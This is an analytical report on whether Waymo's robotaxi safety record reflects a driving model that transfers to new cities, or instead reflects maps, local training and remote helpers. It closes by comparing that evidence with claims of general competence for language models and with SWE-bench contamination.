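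Driving more miles would have exposed many rare faults in this period, even without new cities. Waymo's rider-only total in its first five cities was about 127 million miles in September 2025 and more than doubled over the next nine months. In the autumn of 2025, its cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, so a fault that appears once in 50 million miles would have turned up about every six months. By the spring of 2026, it would have turned up about every three months.

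### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason. The agency thought earlier cases were likely because the fleet drove so many miles, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

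By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases. In one, a car passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were already designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on. Waymo says the failures began only with this release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

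The main cause was a change Waymo had made to software that its cars also used in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, not anything specific to Atlanta or Austin.

Austin may have recorded so many cases because of school bus cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, looked into a later incident there. The NTSB notes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the bus had stop-arm cameras, which record vehicles that fail to stop.

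Austin accounted for about a tenth of Waymo's rider-only miles between September 2025 and March 2026. If Waymo's cars in other cities had met school buses as often per mile and passed them at the same rate, there would have been roughly 170 cases outside Austin. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Many cases elsewhere may have gone unrecorded, or the cars may have met far fewer school buses there. Some feature of Austin's roads could also have made the fault more likely. A count by city could help separate these explanations, but even the total in NHTSA's latest filing is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

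Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and sent it to the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations happened after that letter, and the district's lawyer wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But some cars had not yet received the fix, so the five cases are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

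The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on behalf of NHTSA whether Waymo would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but called its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

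But Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was on the other side of an undivided road, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt.

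This violation had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The car stopped correctly and asked for help, but a person more than a thousand miles away gave it a false answer. The driving policy still didn't fully handle the situation, because the car had to ask about a bus with its lights flashing and its arms out. The NTSB is investigating this incident along with others in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

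On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of came after Waymo had finished updating the fleet. The fix didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, since the cars had the faulty software for about nine weeks and almost a year passed between the update and the inquiry.

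Suppose 60% of the incidents came after the update. If they were spread over the whole year, the weekly number would have fallen by about 73%. But Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If nearly all the later incidents happened by the end of that month, the weekly number fell by only about 29% at first, and something else must have helped later. The dates of the incidents would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

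### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected the water and classed it as possibly too dangerous to cross, but the car only slowed before driving in. Nobody was hurt. Waymo suspended its service in the city, and TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reported in May that the cars were driving again, but without customers. This interruption, as well as a shortage of cars, probably explains San Antonio's long wait for a full opening.

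According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo decided four days after the incident to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its system. The car had recognised the flood, but on faster roads the system could respond to dangerous water by slowing instead of stopping.

Nothing in that description is specific to San Antonio, and the same software would presumably have driven into the same water in Phoenix. The failure appeared in San Antonio because of the flood there. This is covariate shift, because a driver should stop for deep water in any city, but some cities have more of it. Of the four failures, this one can best be attributed to expanding to a new place.

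Even here, the evidence is weak, because the recall rests on one incident and Waymo had already operated without human drivers for two years in Austin, about 80 miles away, where heavy rain is also common. The cars may have avoided the problem there by luck, or because Waymo's existing weather restrictions kept them off the worst roads.

Waymo first narrowed the cars' operating limits. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where floods were likely. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but wrote in its recall letter that Waymo still had to describe a permanent remedy.

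The restrictions can prevent another incident without making the cars better at handling floods. If no Waymo car enters deep water in the next year, that could mean Waymo kept them all at the depot during storms. Someone also has to find out which roads flood in each new city.

### Closed freeway lanes

Most of the freeway failures happened in cities Waymo knew well, so they are a useful comparison. Of Waymo's 13 areas, Aguilar Prieto lists five where its cars could use freeways before the November pause: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The table shows the incidents whose locations appear in Waymo's first freeway recall or California's account of its ban.

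| Date in 2026 | Place | Waymo cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, Bay Area | 3 | Entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass police who were slowing traffic |

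After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made what it calls "operational mitigations", including better information about closures. Four weeks later, seven cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may either have failed to recognise the construction zone or have given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

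This time, Waymo changed the software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The second fix didn't work either. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the next recall involved eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The first of the 11 incidents came about 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. They presumably include the three cars near Burlingame, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) also describes.

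California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective steps (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, although California's order covered only two. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of the month, it still had no permanent fix, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

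Phoenix and the Bay Area are Waymo's two oldest markets, so unfamiliar cities can't explain the incidents there. Those incidents don't show that newer cities are safer, because Waymo drives most of its miles in the older ones. If many of the other autumn incidents were in Miami or Austin, unfamiliarity could still be a factor in the overall pattern.

Freeways, however, were fairly new to Waymo's cars everywhere, so a new kind of road in a familiar city may be harder for the system than ordinary streets in a new one. Road closures are also hard to prepare for with a map, since workers can put out cones overnight on a road Waymo mapped months earlier.

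The 13 spring incidents were also clustered on just three days. If one car misreads a closure, the cars behind it are likely to make the same mistake because they run the same software. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many different situations the system can't handle, since 13 incidents could come from only three misread closures. But each misreading is also more dangerous, because several cars may drive towards a construction crew instead of one.

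Waymo must show California that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards to regain its freeway permission. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state has given no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Police hand signals

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another for all 4,488 vehicles, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's signals at first, but then something briefly blocked its view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two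 weeks before it announced the recall.

Claims Journal doesn't name the city where this happened, so the collision isn't evidence for or against Waymo's ability to transfer to new cities. An officer's raised hand means much the same throughout the United States, and a passing truck can hide an officer in any city. The fault therefore doesn't seem to be caused by the place, though a city with more roadworks, parades or broken traffic lights would probably reveal it sooner.

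It is too early to tell whether the fix works. Officers direct traffic at only a small share of junctions, so a few weeks without another collision would be likely even if the update had done nothing.

The encounter on Interstate 280 happened on the day Waymo finished the update. Potter writes that a highway patrol officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down. One case involved a person at a junction and the other a police vehicle on a freeway, but in both, the car had to let a police instruction override its usual response to the road. Learning to remember an officer's raised hand may not help the car recognise a rolling roadblock.

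### Does a good injury record answer the concern?

Waymo responded to the November recalls by citing its safety record, which it reports as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. These figures are consistent with the recalls, since neither the closed-lane incidents in October and November nor the school-bus fault that Waymo fixed in 2025 caused any collisions or injuries. Failures that hurt many people would have raised the injury rate.

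Waymo's record is a good argument against the claim that the recalls show its cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. It is a much weaker argument against California's ban, because the comparison behind the 82% figure excludes freeways, so crashes in freeway construction zones would not affect it.

Injury rates are also a slow way to find a fault that is rare but could be very serious. Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 illegal passes of school buses. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the chance of injury per pass could still be 11%. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing the street near a school in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB. No bus was involved. Santa Monica is part of Waymo's established Los Angeles service, so the crash isn't evidence that the cars do worse in new places.

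A fairer test would compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at the same task. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the human standard may be low. Stop-arm cameras could count the illegal passes by each group, but someone would also have to count the vehicles that stopped. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but Waymo's recall report gives neither that rate nor the rate for its own cars.

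## How much of the record is due to the driving model itself?

Waymo's cars have done well in the cities where it has launched service. This may be because its driving model copes with unfamiliar places, but Waymo also picks the cities, trains on them, maps them and employs people to respond to the cars' requests for help. Any of these could help produce a good record even if the model transferred badly to new cities.

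### Biases in the launch record

If Waymo chose cities at random, ran the same unmodified software in each and published the results, comparing the cities would show how well the software transfers. Its actual launches are nothing like this, and most of the differences make the driving model look better.

Waymo chooses which cities to open, and that choice may improve its record. By mid-2026, it listed 29 cities where it was carrying riders, planning a service or gathering driving experience. By December, 15 of them had public riders. Of the other 14, 12 are American, and ten of those have snowier winters than any city Waymo has opened except Denver. Waymo's success rate across the list would be 52% if it could never run a driverless service in any of the 14, and 100% if it could run one in all of them. The launches alone don't show where in that range the true rate falls, but it is probably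 towards the top, because permits and a shortage of cars explain some of the delays. The choice of cities also makes Waymo's task harder in one way, because a taxi company needs customers and therefore goes to large, busy cities, which are harder to drive in than small towns.

Waymo also chooses when to launch in each city, which probably matters more, because it removes the human driver only after a formal safety review. If the driving model performs badly in a city, the record will therefore show a late launch or none at all, rather than a bad one. Waymo announced in November 2021 that it would map New York, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Five years later it has no public riders there, though the state's rules may be the reason.

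The safety review also weakens what looks like the best evidence of transfer, the small variation in Waymo's crash rates between cities. If the cars must meet the same standard in every city before service opens there, their crash rates should be similar afterwards, whether the unmodified software met the standard on the first day or needed a year of retraining.

Local data usually enter the training before a launch. The slides in *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, by Waymo engineer Vanhoucke, list seven of the ten cities that Waymo opened in 2026 among those its cars visited in 2025. Simulation can greatly extend a small amount of local driving. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that starts from a real event and generates camera and lidar data for a different version of it. The record is therefore nearly useless as evidence of zero-shot transfer, but this doesn't bias it as evidence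 for the more modest claim that the system works after local adaptation.

Software updates are more complicated, because they reach all the cities at about the same time. Comparing a new city with Phoenix's early years makes the new city look better, because it opened with better software. Comparing the two over the same months avoids that problem, but what Waymo learns in the new city can also improve its driving in Phoenix, so the gap between them may understate how much the local data helped. A faulty release can make new cities look worse than they are. The release behind the school-bus violations went to most of the fleet, but most of the recorded cases came from Austin.

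New hardware causes a similar problem. Waymo (2026) says it introduced its sixth-generation system partly to expand into places with "extreme winter weather". Vans with this system make up most of the Denver fleet. If Denver has a high crash rate this winter, the cause could be the snow, the city or the new vehicle.

A count of today's driverless services leaves out companies that failed, such as Cruise, which had services in Phoenix, Austin and Houston in the autumn of 2023. This omission makes the industry look better than it has been, though it hardly affects conclusions about Waymo.

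Restrictions on where and when the cars drive also make the system look safer than it is. When Waymo suspends rides during a flood, its record excludes those hours, while the human benchmark still includes people who crashed in the storm. This can't explain 82% fewer injury crashes in five cities with almost no snow, but it could matter a lot in Denver or Boston.

### What maps add

To map a city, Waymo's staff first drive sensor-equipped cars down each street by hand, using lidar to build a 3D picture of it. The company then adds information such as speed limits, lane lines and the positions of traffic signals, and checks the map before sending it to the fleet. If a car later finds that a road has changed, it can reroute itself and upload the change for the others, sometimes after the mapping team has checked it. These details come from Waymo (2020), but according to the company's current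 description, it still maps any new area first, and the cars still use the map to plan their paths.

Waymo's map includes some local law. San Francisco has "safety zones" where buses and streetcars pick up passengers, and a car passing a bus stopped near one must usually slow to 10 mph. Waymo added these zones to its map. Waymo also has to work out which roller shutters and dropped kerbs are real driveways, so that the map shows where another vehicle might pull out.

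Concept shift is the kind of change that a learned policy is least likely to handle without local training, but a map can supply some of the local rules directly. When a Waymo car slows for a bus in a safety zone, it may be following a rule that someone took from the traffic code and added to the map, rather than one the driving model learned. NOMAD's success in Singapore also depended on having the city's lane map.

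However, the maps and the driving model are not entirely separate. The mapping drives also provide training data for the models that recognise objects and predict what other road users will do. Waymo's main AI model can also produce detailed maps from sensor data, according to a company passage quoted in *AI driver learns in simulated environments*. If those maps are good enough to drive with, the cars may need the stored maps less than Waymo's rivals assume, but Waymo hasn't published a test of driving without the stored maps.

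Waymo's cars have other safeguards that affect the record. One layer checks each planned path, and a separate collision-avoidance system can brake if the main system doesn't respond. Gravell presumes in *Waymo AI* that the path-checking layer is not learned. If the driving model proposed unsafe paths more often in Tampa than in Phoenix but these safeguards caught every case, the difference would not appear in the crash rates. Outsiders would learn more about the model from how often the safeguards intervene in each city than from the crashes.

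### How often do the cars ask for help?

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's safety chief said that some of its remote assistance staff were in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). All seven companies then replied to Markey in writing. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, likened its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Interiano wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that a truck follows the staff's suggestions only if it can find a safe way to do so.

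Waymo gave the most useful numbers. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time, half of them in the United States, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same totals. They work out to one agent for every 43 cars and about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent is on duty. Seventy people could not steer a fleet that size, so the software must be doing the moment-to-moment driving.

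The numbers don't show that the cars rarely need help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working nonstop could give one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate must be lower, because agents have quiet periods and also handle tasks such as checking whether a car is clean. But it could be one answer every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

Waymo said in its letter that it tracks requests for help by city and time of day, but it withheld the figures as trade secrets. It did say that requests per mile have fallen "materially" and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. No company appears to have published a rate for any city since.

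May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that such figures could mislead because companies define them differently. That is a good reason not to rank companies by these figures, but one company's figures can still be compared across its cities. If Waymo's cars sent three times as many help requests per mile in Tampa's first month as in Phoenix, that would be good evidence that Tampa was harder for the driving policy.

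Motional said in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now, after it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the cars ask for help less often overall. Motional also said that paths reviewed by its staff can become training data, so remote assistance can be a form of local adaptation. Zoox gives its staff extra training when its service area grows, so the people adapt to a new place along with the software. Tesla's staff can not only advise a car but also, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph.

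### When the help ran out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA (2026). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person first, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is hard if remote assistance treats each one separately.

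The blackout is the closest thing to a public test of the system without its human support, and the result is mixed. Most of the confirmations may have been unnecessary. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution early in its service, and it responded to the blackout by making the cars more decisive. But it did this by sending them information about regional power cuts, so it partly replaced one kind of outside help with another. Waymo also knew San Francisco well, so this was not a failure to transfer to a new city.

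Remote help can also make the record worse. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Does it matter where the competence lies?

Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's chief executives, dismissed fine distinctions between levels of automation in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025): "either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't". One can extend this argument to maps and remote staff. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the car hits anything, not whether it found the stop sign with a neural network or a map. Human drivers also use road signs, satnavs and advice over the phone, and nobody thinks them less able to drive for it. This is the right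 view for a city deciding whether to admit Waymo, and the injury record is strong evidence in Waymo's favour.

Even so, the city should ask about the supports, because some of them can fail everywhere at once. Years of normal operation in San Francisco didn't show what would happen when an outage left hundreds of cars needing remote help in the same hour. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance.

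A claim about learned competence needs different evidence. When Waymo advertises a "generalizable Driver", or Musk says that Tesla's system will work anywhere in the country, they are predicting how it will perform in places nobody has prepared. A good record in prepared places supports that prediction only if the preparation contributed little, and showing this requires removing the preparation or measuring its effect. Senator Edward J. Markey similarly called on the companies to be honest about their "reliance on human help", according to his office's report. The report goes too far in treating their silence as a sign of heavy reliance, since a company might also hide a low rate from competitors. But the companies can't expect outsiders to credit the driving model for their results while they withhold the figures that would show how much it contributed.

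### A test that would separate the model from its supports

A company could settle much of this in one city. It would name the city in advance, so that it couldn't quietly drop a bad result, and preferably draw it by lot. It would then freeze one version of its software and deposit a copy with an outside auditor. Specialists would sit behind the wheel while the cars drove randomly chosen routes across the whole city, in three stages:

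| Stage | Software | Map | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frozen | Ordinary navigation map | The policy without a detailed map or local training |
| 2 | Frozen | Detailed map | How much the map adds |
| 3 | Retrained on local driving | Detailed map | How much the local data add |

The cars could still request remote assistance, but nobody would answer. The company would count the requests, and the specialist would take over if a car got stuck. The company would also run the same frozen software in an established city over the same months, rotating specialists between the two cities so that differences in their caution would cancel out. It would publish its mileage, takeovers, requests for help and blocked paths for each stage and city.

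The third stage also helps distinguish hard cities from poor transfer. If takeovers are frequent in the second stage and retraining hardly reduces them, the streets are probably difficult for any version of the system. If retraining removes most of the takeovers, the policy had transferred badly.

At Waymo's 2025 average of 19,234 miles per disengagement, reliably detecting a doubled disengagement rate would take about 170,000 miles in each frozen stage. Ten cars each driving 150 miles a day would need almost four months to cover that distance. A larger drop in performance would show up much sooner.

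Keeping local data out may be the hardest condition to meet. Waymo has already driven in most of the large American cities it might choose, so it would have to pick somewhere new or retrain its model without recordings from the test city. The first stage could also be unfair to a system designed around detailed maps, and Waymo might reasonably let its cars use maps they had made themselves. Companies would object to publishing trade secrets, but they could publish only the ratio of the new city's rate to the established city's rate. Naming an area would be easy, since regulators already approve service areas in advance. For example, one Waymo filing includes a map that California approved on 21 November 2025.

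No existing evidence meets all these conditions. Wang and colleagues come close in design because they fix the policy and control the amount of local information, but they use a small model in a simulator. Waymo has met one condition by naming Toronto about two years before its first planned rides there. It would meet several more if it published the results of the comparison it makes on entering each city.

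Among commercial systems, Wayve's move to America comes closest to showing how much the driving model itself contributes, because the company compared the model's performance before and after local training. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* credits Wayve with deploying in hundreds of cities without detailed maps, but a human supervised that driving. The model initially performed at roughly a fortieth of its British level in America, but it was also driving in another country and on the other side of the road for the first time. Waymo's driving model probably loses far less performance between Phoenix and Tampa, but only Waymo has the data to show how much.

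## What does the driving record imply for claims of general competence in other AI systems?

When Anthropic launched the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" and exceptional at software engineering, vision, scientific research "and many other areas". A company whose work resembles none of the benchmarks has to guess how much of that performance it will get. A city waiting for robotaxis also has to guess how well they will drive there, but it can look at their record in other cities.

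Optimists about AI point out that learned driving systems now carry passengers in many cities, and they expect other learned systems to cope with new settings too. Sceptics reply that every city took mapping, local data and support staff, so a claim that an AI system works anywhere deserves suspicion. Both arguments hold only if whatever produced the result in cars is also present in language models, and showing that requires evidence about language models themselves.

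### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Around 2014, he took a demonstration ride in an early Waymo car. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was close. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he explained the long delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes as much work as the last. A driverless taxi needs many nines, compared with one for a demonstration. Karpathy thinks the same is true of serious software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

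Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. A nine is a tenfold improvement, or about 3.3 doublings. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that Tesla's supervised system was doubling its time between failures about every 20 months. At that slower pace, each nine takes about five and a half years. The two estimates may cover different years and count different failures.

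Language models have improved faster. METR measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In software, mathematics and science questions, it was doubling every two to six months. If errors strike at a constant rate during a task, the horizon also gives the chance of finishing a task of any other length:

chance of success = 2^(−task length ÷ time horizon)

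*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at about 12 hours. By this formula, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about ten minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about one minute. Each extra nine of reliability at a given task length requires a horizon ten times as long, which would take 7 to 20 months at the pace METR measured. Karpathy's march of nines would still apply, but at three to ten times Tesla's pace.

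That comparison may make language models look better than they are. METR used results from real use only for driving. For the other fields it used benchmarks, which it expects to be easier than real work, and it doesn't know whether performance on real work is improving as quickly.

### "A different city"

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that developers spent much of those years giving cars basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. He suggested that bringing AI into a new kind of work would be like taking a car with current models to "a different city", which would be hard but wouldn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this language models already provide, and said they still have many gaps. But he agreed that software can spread much faster than anything physical.

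Waymo prepared for Tampa in less than ten months, which supports Patel's time estimate. But expanding to a new city has involved local data, months of supervision and a restricted initial service. A developer who says a model will do well in an unfamiliar workplace on its first day is claiming more than any robotaxi company has demonstrated.

Karpathy also argued that robotaxi companies hadn't removed the human driver, only "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo's later staffing figures rule out large-scale remote driving.

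His opinion of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, has since improved. In October 2025 he compared coding agents to schoolchildren. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying of Claude Fable 5, "You can ask for anything". His newer view may still be consistent with the march of nines, because several of his examples, such as explainers, dashboards and single-use apps, are jobs in which a mistake does little harm, and he had already exempted casual programming from the argument.

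### Brooks's scorecard

In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he scores them every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that some technologies seem to have arrived only because people do part of the work out of sight. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money.

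Brooks's mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer service agents, remote staff who can tell a car what to do, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Brooks had predicted that truly driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts services like Waymo's towards that total and still expects to be right.

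In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the user bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and argued that a car that drives about 10,000 miles per disengagement is self-driving by any sensible standard. But that figure leaves out the questions that driverless cars send to remote staff. The rate of those requests would settle the argument, but it hasn't been published.

The evidence for Brooks's forecasts is mixed. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, but by November it was running cars without staff on board in at least seven cities. He expected Waymo to double its number of cities in 2026, and it tripled them. Waymo would now need slightly more than three times as many cities to reach 50 in 2027, while Brooks had assumed it would need five times as many. His prediction that it won't reach 50 by the end of that year will probably hold,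 but by a smaller margin than he expected.

He applies the same view to language models. He expects successful products to depend on mechanisms that keep the model "boxed in", and doubts that more training alone will be enough. Waymo takes a similar position on driving. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that this argument also favours Waymo, which has years of testing behind it.

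The optimists' case rests mainly on Waymo's results. *Advancements In Self-Driving Cars* treats it as certain that Waymo's cars are far safer than human drivers, and names regulation as the barrier to new cities. The injury record supports the safety claim, but regulation isn't the only barrier, since Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes in two of its oldest markets. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* calls it "rather unlikely" that AI progress will stall soon. But a fast-improving model can still fail in a new setting, so the pace of progress doesn't settle whether its abilities will transfer.

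### Good averages and broken conventions

The driving record suggests that a good average can hide failures in rare situations, local or not. Waymo's injury rates were similar in five cities, yet its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Because that fault came from a software release rather than a local custom, it doesn't show that rare local rules cause failures.

The closest test of this with language models uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model reads a problem's description and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed changes that had passed those tests and judged whether they would accept each one into the project.

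*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that maintainers rejected about half of the agents' changes, for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions. Differences in conventions closely resemble concept shift, because the same change can be right in one project and wrong in another. But poor code would be a problem in any project, so the share that failed for local reasons must be smaller than half. Maintainers also reject changes by human programmers, so the result doesn't measure how far agents fall short of people.

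The three projects are also public and well known. A private company's code, with its unwritten conventions, would probably be less familiar to a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar point by comparing a model's performance to that of a new hire or an outside contractor, not an experienced employee who knows the workplace.

Newer models do better at this. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The tasks differ from METR's, so these figures don't show whether the gap METR found has closed.

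Benchmarks of this size can't measure rare failures. If a model attempts *n* independent tasks and never fails, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 500 problems is therefore compatible with one failure in 170 tasks. That is about two nines of reliability, far fewer than Karpathy argues critical software needs.

### When the test is in the training data

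Driving planners score higher on NAVSIM when they have trained on the streets used in the test. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has the same weakness. Its problems come from 12 public Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and developers train their models on public code.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Google's model reproduced details of one fix when given only the problem's identification number.

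OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features the description didn't mention. A model that solved all but the flawed problems would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

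Flawed tests can hide a model's real ability, but memory of the answers inflates its score, especially on the flawed problems, where it supplies the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a later version of the software that contained the feature the hidden test required. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Memory could therefore explain a gain as large as six months of apparent progress, though some of the solutions may have been good guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of the tasks too.

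Poh and colleagues could measure this effect in driving because they trained a second copy of each planner without the overlapping streets. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial language model in this way. OpenAI's test shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points that added to their scores.

Even without the overlap, SWE-bench Verified wouldn't be a test of general ability. Brand and Denain note that it consists mostly of simple bug fixes in familiar projects. A model could do that work well without help from the overlap and still struggle to design a new program.

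### Freelance work that models haven't seen

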